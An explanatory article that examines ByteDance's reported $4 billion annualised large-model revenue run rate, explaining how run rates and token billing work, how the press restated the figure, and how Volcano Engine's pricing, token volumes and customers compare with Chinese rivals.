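# ByteDance's $4 billion AI revenue compared with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other Chinese rivals

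## What ByteDance announced in July 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and its mainland Chinese counterpart, Douyin, is now one of China's largest AI developers. On 30 July 2026 it said that its large-model business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year, more than all other Chinese model companies combined. Large models are the AI systems that run products such as chatbots and video generators. ByteDance had never before given a figure for its revenue from them, according to *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

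How ByteDance ranks against its Chinese rivals depends on what counts as AI revenue. Some companies include the rent that customers pay for AI chips, while others count only sales of access to models. Alibaba was already ahead of ByteDance when ByteDance made its announcement, based on the broadest measure that Alibaba publishes.

### The company and its products

ByteDance is not publicly listed and does not publish full accounts. While the sale of TikTok's American business was still pending, Fortune cited media reports that put ByteDance's revenue at $155 billion. The $4 billion in AI revenue would be less than 3% of that total.

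In April 2026, ByteDance released some operating data for 2025. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reported that revenue had grown by nearly 20% in China and nearly 50% overseas, while net profit had fallen by more than 70%. Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, attributed the fall mainly to changes in the cost of preferred stock and options, which do not reflect operations. Outsiders cannot convert these percentage changes into amounts without a starting figure. Amounts tend to come from leaks. For example, The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* is based on three people with knowledge of the results.

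Estimates of ByteDance's total value also differ. Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) put it at $550 billion in March. The Hurun Research Institute, which ranks unlisted companies, valued ByteDance at 3.26 trillion yuan (roughly $480 billion) in June. That placed it third in the world and first in China, according to Ding's *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”* (2026).

The $4 billion figure may be correct, but nobody outside ByteDance can check it against published accounts. Investors can do that for at least some of the figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are listed and report every quarter.

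Discussions of this revenue often mention four ByteDance names. Doubao is both a chatbot and the family of language models behind it. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Reshuffles Feishu* (2026) reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users of the chatbot app in June 2026, 172% more than a year earlier. Volcano Engine, spelled Volcengine in some English reports, is the cloud arm, which sells access to ByteDance's models to businesses that want to build on them. Lark, called Feishu in Chinese, is workplace software for chat, documents and meetings. Seedance is a model that generates video.

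### The statement of 30 July

The $4 billion figure came out on the day ByteDance announced a reorganisation that split Lark's staff between Doubao and Volcano Engine. *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026), published in Caixin's Chinese edition, gives the clearest attribution. It cites ByteDance as saying that its large-model business had reached an annualised revenue run rate (ARR) of $4 billion, based on average consumption in July. ByteDance also said this was higher than the combined ARR of all other Chinese model companies.

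Other Chinese newspapers printed nearly the same sentence, including the unusual phrase about average consumption. They included National Business Daily, whose report appears in Securities Times' *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合*, and Beijing Business Today, which Ding cites. They probably all worked from one text that the company supplied. National Business Daily does not name ByteDance as the source and opens the sentence with "it is understood", so its readers could take the figure for the newspaper's own finding.

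The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, saw a ByteDance memo, and The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026) relays the newspaper's report. The Next Web attributes the plan to break up Lark to the memo but doesn't make clear whether the $4 billion figure also came from it. Huxiu's summary seems to place the plan and the figure in one internal email. TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) describes the reorganisation on the same day but gives no revenue figure. The figure comes from ByteDance either way, and none of these reports cites an auditor or a research firm to support it.

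ByteDance did not break the revenue down by product, as Huxiu pointed out, so readers have to infer what the "large-model business" includes. The reports contain no profit figure for the business and no earlier run rate for calculating its growth. Huxiu converted the revenue figure to about 27.2 billion yuan and compared it with the $25 billion mid-year run rate of OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. ByteDance's figure is about a sixth of OpenAI's.

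ByteDance also did not identify the companies in its comparison, as Caixin Global noted. Three large groups and a handful of start-ups are the obvious candidates:

- Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of models. QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users of its Qwen app in June 2026.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and publishes games. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, had about 50 million monthly users in the same QuestMobile data, which Caixin Global's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) reproduces.
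- Baidu runs a search engine and was early to charge for a chatbot. It put a price on Ernie Bot in November 2023 and, by Huxiu's account, went back to a free service in April 2025 under pressure from DeepSeek.
- DeepSeek is a start-up with a free chatbot, which had 130 million monthly users in June, and earns most of its money from developers who pay to use its models.
- Moonshot AI, also a start-up, makes the Kimi models and chatbot, and likewise earns mostly from developers.
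- Zhipu sells access to its models and a subscription for programmers.

Only the last three are strictly model companies, meaning that models are their main business. Models are one business among many for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and it is unclear from ByteDance's sentence whether the company counted them.

### Terms for AI revenue

A *token*, roughly a short piece of a word, is the unit by which suppliers measure and bill language model use. If a supplier charges 2 yuan per million tokens, a customer whose requests and answers total 500 million tokens in a month owes 1,000 yuan.

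*Model services*, which the industry calls model-as-a-service (MaaS), are access to a model that runs on the supplier's own machines, billed by use. For example, a bank buys a model service when it pays by the token for a Doubao model on Volcano Engine to summarise customer complaints.

*Compute rental* means renting AI chips and servers to customers, who run their own work on them. If the same bank rents a hundred chips for a month to train its own fraud detector, it pays for the chips and the month, whatever it does with them. The supplier does not need a good model, or any model, so a large income from compute rental is poor evidence that customers want a company's models. A total that mixes compute rental with model services is also hard to compare with one that does not.

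A *run rate* is the revenue of a short period, often one month, scaled up to a year. *Recognised revenue* is what a company has booked in its accounts for a period that has ended. If a firm's monthly sales grow steadily from 1 million yuan in January to 7 million in July, its run rate in July is twelve times 7 million, or 84 million yuan. Its recognised revenue for January to July is 28 million. If the growth continues, its accounts for the calendar year will show 78 million, and it will take in 162 million in the twelve months after July. The run rate differs from all three totals because it describes the size of the business in July, expressed as a yearly figure that people find easier to compare.

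ByteDance's $4 billion is a run rate on a consumption basis, which means that it starts from what customers used in July.

### How the wording changed in the press

The Next Web's article, published on the day of the announcement, left out that the $4 billion was a run rate. It says that ByteDance "now makes about $4bn a year from AI" and later that a firm that "can already book $4bn" has a head start on its rivals. Both phrases describe money that ByteDance has earned over a full year. Booking revenue means recognising it, and ByteDance had made no statement about recognised revenue. This is the same mistake as crediting the firm in the example above with sales of 84 million yuan when it has so far taken in 28 million.

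The same sentence changed "large-model business" to "AI", but AI at ByteDance includes more than the sale of models. The systems that choose videos and advertisements on TikTok and Douyin are AI too, and a cloud company can rent out AI chips without selling access to any model. Under the label "AI", the $4 billion looks comparable with every other company's AI revenue, however that company defines it. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) uses "AI revenue" in its headline and "large-model business" in the sentence beneath it, though it describes the figure as a run rate in both places.

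Caixin Global's English text, by contrast, narrowed the term to "large-language-model" business, where the Chinese says only "large model". The passage comes from a digest that the site labels as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what ByteDance meant. Taken literally, the narrower term would exclude Seedance, which produces video, and lead readers to attribute the whole $4 billion to text.

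Huxiu's headline attributes the revenue to Doubao, which is defensible if the name refers to the family of models. It could mislead readers who think of the chatbot, because the same commentary infers from public clues that roughly nine-tenths of the revenue does not come from consumers.

ByteDance's $4 billion figure is a run rate based on July and doesn't forecast later months, though Semafor wrote that the company "boasts the highest annual AI revenue projection among its peers". ByteDance may well expect the business to grow, in which case its own projection would be higher. By 10 November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* had included the figure in its total. An estimate usually comes from an outsider who has weighed some evidence, but this figure came from ByteDance itself.

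The comparison with rivals also changed. ByteDance had compared itself with the other model companies combined, without naming any. According to The Next Web, the South China Morning Post instead said that $4 billion was the largest AI figure any Chinese company had publicly claimed. The Next Web added that the figure was more than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba had disclosed. For Alibaba, that is doubtful. Alibaba publishes a narrow measure, for model and application services, and a broad one, for AI-related products, which also includes compute rental. An article that describes ByteDance's revenue as money "from AI" should take the broad measure into account.

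## How the $4 billion run rate is calculated

ByteDance's $4 billion is a yearly figure based only on July. At 6.785 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Alibaba's accounts for the June quarter, it equals about 27.1 billion yuan a year. That is 2.26 billion yuan a month, or 74 million a day. Huxiu used a slightly different exchange rate to get 27.2 billion yuan.

### How July became a year

The phrase "average consumption" suggests that ByteDance multiplied its average daily sales in July by 365, though it could have multiplied the month's total by 12. Because July has 31 days, multiplying by 12 would give a result about 2% higher.

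The length of the period matters more, and companies choose different ones. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reportedly multiplies 28 days of pay-by-use sales by 13, then adds a month's subscription sales multiplied by 12. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this formula on his blog (Willison (2026)) from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from a person familiar with the matter. Tencent used only seven days for WorkBuddy, its AI office assistant, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). A $500 million run rate calculated that way is based on one week's sales of about $9.6 million. According to Yicai's Chinese version of the article, the shortest reasonable period to annualise is a month by industry convention, and a quarter is steadier.

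ByteDance used one month, which just meets that convention. But the company has not published its formula, so outsiders don't know whether it treats subscriptions separately, as Anthropic does, or leaves them out.

### Estimated revenue in the twelve months to July

When sales are growing, a run rate exceeds the past year's revenue, and faster growth widens the gap. A leaked figure for 2025 gives a rough idea of the gap for ByteDance. Volcano Engine's model services earned about 1.5 billion yuan that year, according to *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* (Wang, 2026). KrASIA's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* (2026) gives the same figure and credits the Chinese business site 36Kr. Wang cites only market information, so both reports may come from the same leak. If the figure is right and covers the same business as the $4 billion, ByteDance sold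 about 50% more in July 2026 than in all of 2025.

Suppose that revenue grew by the same percentage, *g*, every month from January 2025 to July 2026. Revenue one month before July was then 2.26 billion yuan divided by (1 + *g*), revenue two months before was 2.26 billion divided by (1 + *g*)², and so on. December 2025 lies seven months before July and January 2025 lies eighteen months before, so the total for 2025 is:

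2.26 × [1/(1 + *g*)⁷ + 1/(1 + *g*)⁸ + … + 1/(1 + *g*)¹⁸] billion yuan

With *g* at 30%, the sum in brackets is 0.66 and the total is 1.49 billion yuan, very close to the reported 1.5 billion. The same growth rate gives these amounts for the twelve months to July:

| Month | Estimated revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.13 |
| September 2025 | 0.16 |
| October 2025 | 0.21 |
| November 2025 | 0.28 |
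| December 2025 | 0.36 |
| January 2026 | 0.47 |
| February 2026 | 0.61 |
| March 2026 | 0.79 |
| April 2026 | 1.03 |
| May 2026 | 1.34 |
| June 2026 | 1.74 |
| July 2026 | 2.26 |
| **Total** | **9.38** |

The total of about 9.4 billion yuan, or $1.4 billion, is roughly a third of the $4 billion headline figure. June and July account for more than two-fifths of that total. By the same estimate, ByteDance's run rate would have been about $3.1 billion if it had annualised May, June and July together instead of a single month.

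Growth of 30% a month is comparable to the reported growth in token use. A person close to Volcano Engine said that average daily use was rising by nearly 40% a month, according to KrASIA. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), which relays the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported in March that daily use had risen by over 60% in less than two months, or at least 26% a month. Growth may have slowed afterwards. On 1 August, Huxiu cited a daily total of 180 trillion tokens, 80% above the March level. If ByteDance had only just reached that total, growth since March averaged about 15% a month. Token use is an imperfect guide to revenue because prices differ between models and many tokens bring in nothing.

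Revenue probably rose less smoothly than the table shows, and a jump in the spring would fit the reports better. ByteDance released its video model, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026, and Wang reported that the model was earning more than 1 billion yuan a month by early June. The table has 1.34 billion yuan for all model services in May, which leaves little for services other than video.

Even so, past revenue must have been well below the run rate. If ByteDance had matched July's revenue in every month from January, it would have taken in 15.8 billion yuan by the end of July. Adding the 1.5 billion yuan from all of 2025 gives 17.3 billion yuan, or about $2.6 billion, which is less than two-thirds of $4 billion. The true total could be higher only if revenue in some earlier month exceeded July's or if the 2025 figure left out part of the business.

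The 1.5 billion yuan covers model services at Volcano Engine, whereas ByteDance's "large-model business" might also include Doubao subscriptions or AI features in Lark. If the wider business had earned twice as much in 2025, it would have needed to grow only about 21% a month to reach July's level. Its revenue for the twelve months to July would then have been about 11.6 billion yuan, which is more than the 9.4 billion in the table but only 43% of the headline figure.

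Volcano Engine's sales target gives another reason to doubt that the two figures match. In April, ByteDance reportedly raised its 2026 sales target for Volcano Engine's model services to 15 billion yuan. If revenue followed the path in the table, these services would bring in 19.5 billion yuan in 2026 even with no growth after July. Perhaps sales outran the target, which ByteDance had been raising almost every month, or perhaps some of the $4 billion came from outside Volcano Engine's model services.

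### What "average consumption" leaves open

ByteDance's statement uses the Chinese word *xiaohao* (consumption), which can mean a quantity used or an amount spent. ByteDance must have applied a price to the tokens customers used in July to get a dollar figure, but it has not said which price it applied or whose use it counted.

The $4 billion run rate would overstate ByteDance's sales if it were based on list prices and customers paid less. For example, if customers paid 20% less than list price on average, the run rate based on actual sales would be $3.2 billion. ByteDance has not disclosed its average discount. Wang reports that Volcano Engine gave customers with signed cooperation agreements priority when Seedance ran short of computing capacity. Large customers often negotiate prices in such agreements, but the terms are not public.

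**Prepaid credits and vouchers.** If a studio buys 10,000 yuan of credits in June and uses 3,000 yuan of them in July, a consumption basis counts 3,000 yuan for July, much as accountants normally would. This is stricter than counting cash received, which would include all 10,000 yuan in June. Free vouchers let customers use tokens without paying, so if ByteDance counted that use at full price, its run rate is too high. Huxiu writes that large numbers of tokens go out free or under internal settlement, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them, if any, are included in the $4 billion.

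ByteDance may have left out fees for one-off projects, such as installing a model on a bank's own servers, because they are revenue from large models but not consumption in the ordinary sense. If so, the whole business earned somewhat more than 2.26 billion yuan in July. Including such fees would have inflated the run rate, since a single project worth 100 million yuan in July would add 1.2 billion yuan to the yearly figure despite having no prospect of recurring. ByteDance has not said whether it counted them. Metered use can also be unusually high in one month. Demand for Seedance during the Spring Festival holiday in February was so heavy that some users waited hours for a clip of ten-odd seconds, according to Wang. It is unclear whether July was a typical month.

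Use by ByteDance's own apps could change the figure more than any of the other unknowns. Huxiu reports that Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, has said the 180 trillion daily tokens include internal use and the Doubao app. If Volcano Engine charges the Doubao team for this use, the charge is income for Volcano Engine and a cost for the Doubao team. ByteDance's group accounts would cancel the two out, but a run rate for one business may still include the income.

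The Doubao app used tens of millions of yuan of computing a day in May, according to a LatePost estimate cited in TMTPost's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. If ByteDance counted, say, 30 million yuan a day of this use as consumption, it would make up 40% of the 74 million yuan.

A rough calculation suggests that ByteDance did not count all its tokens at outside prices. Its 27.1 billion yuan a year, spread over 180 trillion tokens a day, comes to 0.41 yuan per million tokens. Huxiu valued the same volume at the low end of outside prices and got 33 billion to 66 billion yuan a year, or 0.50 to 1.00 yuan per million, though it calls this estimate a directional reference only. The gap is wider without Seedance, because if video still brought in 1 billion yuan a month in July, the remaining revenue would average only about 0.23 yuan per million across all tokens. ByteDance therefore probably left out much of its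 own apps' use or counted it at a low internal price, but the calculation does not show which.

### The share of ByteDance's total revenue

ByteDance's revenue reached $120 billion in the first half of 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), which relays The Information's leaked figures. Doubling this gives $240 billion a year. The $4 billion large-model run rate is 1.7% of that. The share would be higher using the $155 billion in older press reports, but Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, assigns that figure to 2024. Sacra estimates 2025 revenue at $186 billion, which would make the share 2.2%, although this compares a July 2026 rate with the previous year's sales.

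The share would be even lower if measured by recognised revenue. The table above implies that large models brought in about 6 billion yuan ($0.9 billion) from January to June 2026, or 0.7% of the group's revenue in those months. Total revenue rose by roughly $28 billion from the first half of 2025, and large models would account for only about 3% of that increase. TechNode says TikTok's international advertising and online shopping played a major part in the growth.

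These shares leave out any advertising revenue that ByteDance's recommendation systems bring in.

### Figures since July

ByteDance does not appear to have published a newer total. EconoTimes still used $4 billion in its November estimate, and on 7 December TMTPost gave the July figure as the run rate of the whole large-model business.

ByteDance has, however, released a figure for one product, Doubao Work, an office assistant launched on 25 August. On 18 November it said the product's enterprise customers were bringing in more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million) in ARR. Lü (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*, spells out ARR as annual recurring revenue, whereas Caixin had used annualised revenue run rate in July. Recurring revenue usually means revenue from subscriptions that a company expects customers to renew. A run rate based on consumption carries no such expectation, because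 customers who pay by the token can cut their use from one month to the next.

Adding the $295 million to the $4 billion would risk counting some money twice. Yicai attributes part of Doubao Work's quick start to Lark's existing customers, and Lark already had more than 3 billion yuan in ARR in 2025. The July total may also have included some of the model use behind Doubao Work under another product name. Doubao Work also offers models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, so its customers may be paying partly for access to rivals' models.

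Video sales also appear to have kept growing. Seedance's overseas revenue rose nearly fivefold in six months, according to a person close to Volcano Engine cited by 36Kr and reported in TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). That is about 30% a month, but the article gives no amount in yuan or dollars, and overseas sales make up only half of Seedance's revenue.

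A run rate for a business growing this fast goes out of date quickly. If total sales had kept growing by 30% a month after July, the run rate would have been $11.4 billion by November. At 10% a month, it would have been $5.9 billion. ByteDance has not released the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

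## Model services sold through Volcano Engine

Huxiu inferred that about nine-tenths of the $4 billion does not come from consumers. Most of that money probably comes from companies that pay Volcano Engine each time their software uses a Doubao or Seedance model.

### How Volcano Engine bills a call

A bank might use Volcano Engine to summarize customer complaints. For each complaint, the bank's software sends the text and the bank's instructions to Volcano Ark, the platform where Volcano Engine runs its models. Volcano Ark splits this input into tokens, and the model processes them and then writes a summary one token at a time. Volcano Ark returns the summary to the bank's software, and Volcano Engine charges for both the input and output tokens.

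Doubao 2.1 Pro, the flagship language model, came out on 23 June 2026 at 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to ifeng's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). Output costs more partly because the model has to run again for every token it writes, whereas it can process many input tokens at once. If a request starts with the same text as a recent one, Volcano Engine can reuse its earlier processing of that text, and it charges only 1.2 yuan per million tokens for this *cached input*.

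Suppose each request from the bank has 10,000 input tokens. The first 8,000 are instructions and product terms that never change, and the other 2,000 are the complaint. The summary takes 500 tokens.

| Part of the call | Tokens | Yuan per million tokens | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 8,000 | 1.2 | 0.0096 |
| New input | 2,000 | 6 | 0.0120 |
| Output | 500 | 30 | 0.0150 |
| **Total** | **10,500** | | **0.0366** |

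Processing 100,000 complaints would cost the bank 3,660 yuan, or about $540. Without the discount for cached input, it would cost 7,500 yuan. The summaries make up less than 5% of the tokens but 41% of the bill.

The bank pays an average of 3.5 yuan per million tokens, but other customers can pay much less for the same model. Zhang Yaqi reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that Volcano Engine puts the average at 1.96 yuan for coding and agent work. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and calls the model at each one. It sends much of the same text each time, so most of its input is cached. A mix of 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output would average almost exactly 1.96 yuan.

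These prices seem to have held since the launch. On 30 August, AnotherWrapper's price-tracking page, *Seed 2.1 Pro Pricing* (2026), gave a cost of about $0.18 for a request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, which matches the June list prices. Large customers may pay less, since AnotherWrapper also mentions volume and batch discounts.

### Doubao prices since 2024

Volcano Engine was among the first companies to cut prices in China's 2024 price war. It charged 0.8 yuan per million tokens, according to Juchao Wave's *专业版发布* (2026). In June 2025, Doubao 1.6 still cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens for short requests, as Zhou reported in *使用成本降至三分之一 字节大模型战略升级*. Flagship prices have risen steeply since. The table's last column gives the cost of the bank's call under each price list, without discounts for cached input.

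| Date | Model | Input (yuan per million tokens) | Output (yuan per million tokens) | Bank's call (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Doubao 1.6 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.012 |
| July 2025 | Doubao 1.6 Flash | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| February 2026 | Doubao 2.0 Pro | 3.2 | 16 | 0.040 |
| June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | 3 | 15 | 0.038 |
| June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Pro | 6 | 30 | 0.075 |

*ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) gives the Flash prices. The Doubao 2.0 Pro prices come from two unofficial listings with matching prices, xairouter's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro* and token-plan's *豆包 API*.

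The bank's call costs about six times as much on the newest flagship as it did on Doubao 1.6 a year earlier. The increase may be smaller for long requests, because Doubao 1.6 cost more above about 32,000 tokens of input, while Volcano Engine describes the price of 2.1 Pro as uniform. The prices shown for Doubao 1.6 and 2.0 Pro apply only up to that threshold.

Customers also get a more capable model for the higher price, and those who don't need it can choose Doubao 2.1 Turbo, a lighter version that costs slightly less than the previous flagship.

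Prices do not appear to have risen further since June, and two have fallen. In November, ByteDance released Seedream 5.5, an image model that edits a picture for about 0.28 yuan, less than half the cost of the previous version (Lü, *豆包新图像模型价格下降*, 2026). In the same week, the Doubao Work office assistant temporarily reduced the credits users spend on Doubao 2.1 Lite, a smaller language model. ifeng's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026) reported this reduction and still listed 2.1 Pro as the other Doubao model on offer.

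Other Chinese suppliers have taken different approaches to pricing. By late June, Zhipu had raised its prices three times in 2026, with increases of at least 30% across its models, Juchao Wave reported. Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud had cut back free use, while DeepSeek made a promotional discount on its V4-Pro model permanent.

### Daily token use

Volcano Engine publishes its token volumes far more often than its revenue. The figures below are daily averages for Doubao models.

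| Date | Tokens per day (trillion) |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 0.12 |
| May 2025 | 16.4 |
| September 2025 | over 30 |
| March 2026 | over 100 |
| April 2026 | over 120 |
| June 2026 | over 180 |

The first figure follows from Zhang Xinyue's report that use rose 137-fold in the year after Doubao's launch. The April figure comes from Cheng (2026), *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*. Cheng also reported that use had doubled in three months, which implies around 60 trillion daily tokens at the start of the year. KrASIA reported that use rose only 50% between the end of 2025 and June. That cannot be right if the March figure is correct, and 50% fits the growth since April much better.

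ByteDance does not appear to have updated the total since Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, announced it on 23 June, more than a month before Huxiu cited it. Token use therefore grew about 22% a month from late March, faster than the 15% that a date of 1 August would imply. Revenue may have grown faster still, at 30% a month, which is plausible because the flagship's price nearly doubled in June and video costs much more per token than text.

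China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Doubao's total would be over a third of that, although it includes some use abroad.

### Why tokens do not convert directly into revenue

The July run rate works out to only 0.41 yuan per million Doubao tokens, about a fifth of the price Volcano Engine quotes for coding on its flagship model. Many of the tokens must therefore have brought in little or no revenue.

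The Doubao app is the clearest case of heavy use that adds to the token count but brings in little revenue. More than 200 million people used it each day in the first half of 2026, yet it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on online shopping, according to a LatePost report that ifeng cites in *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). By comparison, the July run rate equals 74 million yuan a day.

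Figures for 2025 suggest that outside customers accounted for a minority of Doubao's tokens. Customers used 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds that year, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That share comes to 962 trillion tokens. But Doubao was handling 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May, so even without further growth it would have handled 3,500 trillion from June to December alone. ByteDance's own apps probably account for most of the difference.

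If Volcano Engine earned 1.5 billion yuan from model services in 2025 and sold 962 trillion tokens to outside customers, it received an average of roughly 1.56 yuan per million tokens. At that price, the July run rate would require sales of about 48 trillion tokens a day, roughly a quarter of Doubao's total. The actual number of tokens sold is probably lower, because flagship prices have risen and customers now buy more video.

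Revenue per token also depends heavily on the model. A trillion tokens of input to Doubao 1.6 Flash cost 150,000 yuan at the 2025 price. A trillion tokens of coding work on Doubao 2.1 Pro would cost 1.96 million yuan at Volcano Engine's quoted average. ByteDance priced Seedance 2.0 at 46 yuan per million tokens in March, according to DoNews' *豆包大模型*, a list of short news items. At that price, a trillion tokens of video would cost 46 million yuan. A supplier could therefore double its token count by giving away its cheapest model and barely change its revenue.

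The research firm IDC has forecast that China will use 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and that suppliers will earn 18.6 billion yuan from them, or 0.47 yuan per million. This is close to ByteDance's 0.41 yuan, but the match may be a coincidence, because ByteDance's token count includes its own apps while IDC's forecast covers the market for model services. The forecast may also be too low, since ByteDance's July run rate alone was nearly 50% higher than the revenue IDC expected for the whole market.

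### Revenue history and targets

Volcano Engine's total revenue was more than 12 billion yuan in 2024, and it aimed for more than 25 billion in 2025, according to Zhang Xinyue. Model services reportedly brought in 1.5 billion yuan in 2025, which would be 6% of that year's target.

ByteDance expects model services to grow much faster than the rest. At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine's 2026 revenue target for them was 10 billion yuan, nearly seven times their 2025 revenue. In March, CnTechPost cited a report that the company had raised the target. By April it was 15 billion yuan, ten times the 2025 revenue, and Wang wrote in June that the target was still rising every month.

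36Kr asked Tan about the 15 billion yuan in an interview that KrASIA translated. Tan would not discuss figures, but said that Volcano Engine had raised its target for the year and would definitely meet the original one. Tan said that each year the team finds the January target too hard, nearly reaches it by the middle of the year and then gets a higher one. Volcano Engine originally hoped to earn 100 billion yuan a year by 2030. It brought that date forward in 2025, and Tan said it would do so again in 2026.

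ByteDance will probably pass 15 billion yuan in 2026, though no higher target has become public. If all of the $4 billion came from model services and revenue stayed at July's level, the second half of the year would bring in 13.6 billion yuan. To reach 15 billion, Volcano Engine would then have needed only 1.4 billion from the first half, when Seedance alone reached more than 1 billion a month.

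### Who buys

More than 1.1 million companies and individuals use the models on Volcano Ark, according to ifeng. Volcano Engine pays particular attention to companies that have used over a trillion tokens, of which there were 100 at the end of 2025, 140 in April and 200 in June. Securities Times reported that they include internet companies, manufacturers, financial firms and carmakers. It gives the threshold as a trillion tokens a year, whereas Cheng and KrASIA describe it as a cumulative total, which is easier to reach. Tan said that almost none of the original 100 had left.

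At 1.96 yuan per million tokens, a company that used exactly one trillion tokens a year would pay 1.96 million yuan. Together, 200 such companies would pay 392 million yuan, or 1.4% of the July run rate. Some must use far more tokens, or buy more expensive services such as video.

Several of the named customers build Doubao into their own products. Zhang Yaqi lists WPS, an office software suite, and the Chinese version of Unity, a program for making games. Securities Times' *Token调用量突破一百八十万亿 豆包大模型跨越“质变点”* lists the phone maker OPPO and the appliance maker Midea among its keywords. Outside China, agencies of the advertising group WPP work with Volcano Engine, Tan told 36Kr.

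**Cars.** The car industry is the only one with an outside estimate of Volcano Engine's revenue. IDC valued the Chinese market for in-car AI at 710 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and put Volcano Engine's share at 45%, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). The market includes development software, model services, applications and continuing support, but not screens or chips.

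Volcano Engine's share comes to about 320 million yuan for six months. Annualized, that is 2.4% of the July run rate, and some of it is for work other than model services. Doubao is installed in more than 7 million cars from 50 brands, so Volcano Engine earned roughly 46 yuan per car over the half-year. Gasgoo published the car total in October, so the amount per car would be somewhat higher if fewer cars had Doubao during those six months.

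Carmakers pay according to use, so revenue can continue for years after a car is sold. Drivers make more than 30 million requests a day. Tesla began adding Doubao to its Model 3 and Model Y in China in late July, too late to have much effect on ByteDance's figure for that month. IDC expects the whole market to reach 1.66 billion yuan in 2026 and 4.71 billion in 2030. Even if Volcano Engine kept its 45% share, it would earn only about 2.1 billion yuan from cars in 2030, less than ByteDance's large-model business took in during July 2026.

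### Better models or lower prices

Tan says prices are higher because better models are worth more to customers. Tan told 36Kr that Volcano Engine cut prices in 2024 because "models were only worth that much at the time". Tan argues that customers switch to a new tool only if they gain at least two or three times the cost of switching. For example, an advertiser that used to spend 100 yuan filming one second of an advertisement can now pay a few yuan for Seedance. A cheaper model that could not produce a usable advertisement would not give the advertiser that gain.

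Sales so far partly support the argument. Seedance accounted for more than half of Volcano Engine's model services in June, Tan said, even though it costs much more per token than any Doubao language model. But the company still promotes its low prices. Volcano Engine advertised Doubao 2.1 Pro as almost 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the launch, Tan promised customers "better models and lower cost," according to Securities Times (translated from Chinese).

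ByteDance most needed a better model for coding. Programmers who use AI agents consume many tokens and can often measure the benefit to their work, which makes coding one of the most valuable uses of a language model. ByteDance started later than Anthropic and OpenAI, as Tan acknowledged, and was behind them as a result, though he thought that Chinese models had caught up around the second quarter of 2026. KrASIA described coding as a gap in ByteDance's range that Doubao 2.1 Pro had addressed.

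Zhidongxi's *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7* reports test results from Volcano Engine in which Doubao 2.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 on programming and beat it on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, with 59.8 points. In a demonstration, the model worked on a chip design for 18 hours and wrote more than 1,300 lines of code, which passed simulation and other checks. In a trial with outside developers, over 60% thought its work on real coding tasks was better than Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Zhang Yaqi.

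The company chose both the tests and the comparison models. Juchao Wave noted that it did not include Claude Fable 5, a more powerful and more expensive model that Anthropic was already selling that month.

Tan proposed annual recurring revenue as a stricter test than benchmarks, arguing that people will pay for a model that has really caught up. ByteDance has not published its revenue from coding, so outsiders cannot apply this test. For coding, developers can call Doubao 2.1 Pro directly or use it in TRAE, ByteDance's programming tool. They can also choose Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version for heavy users of coding and agents that ByteDance updates two to four times a month.

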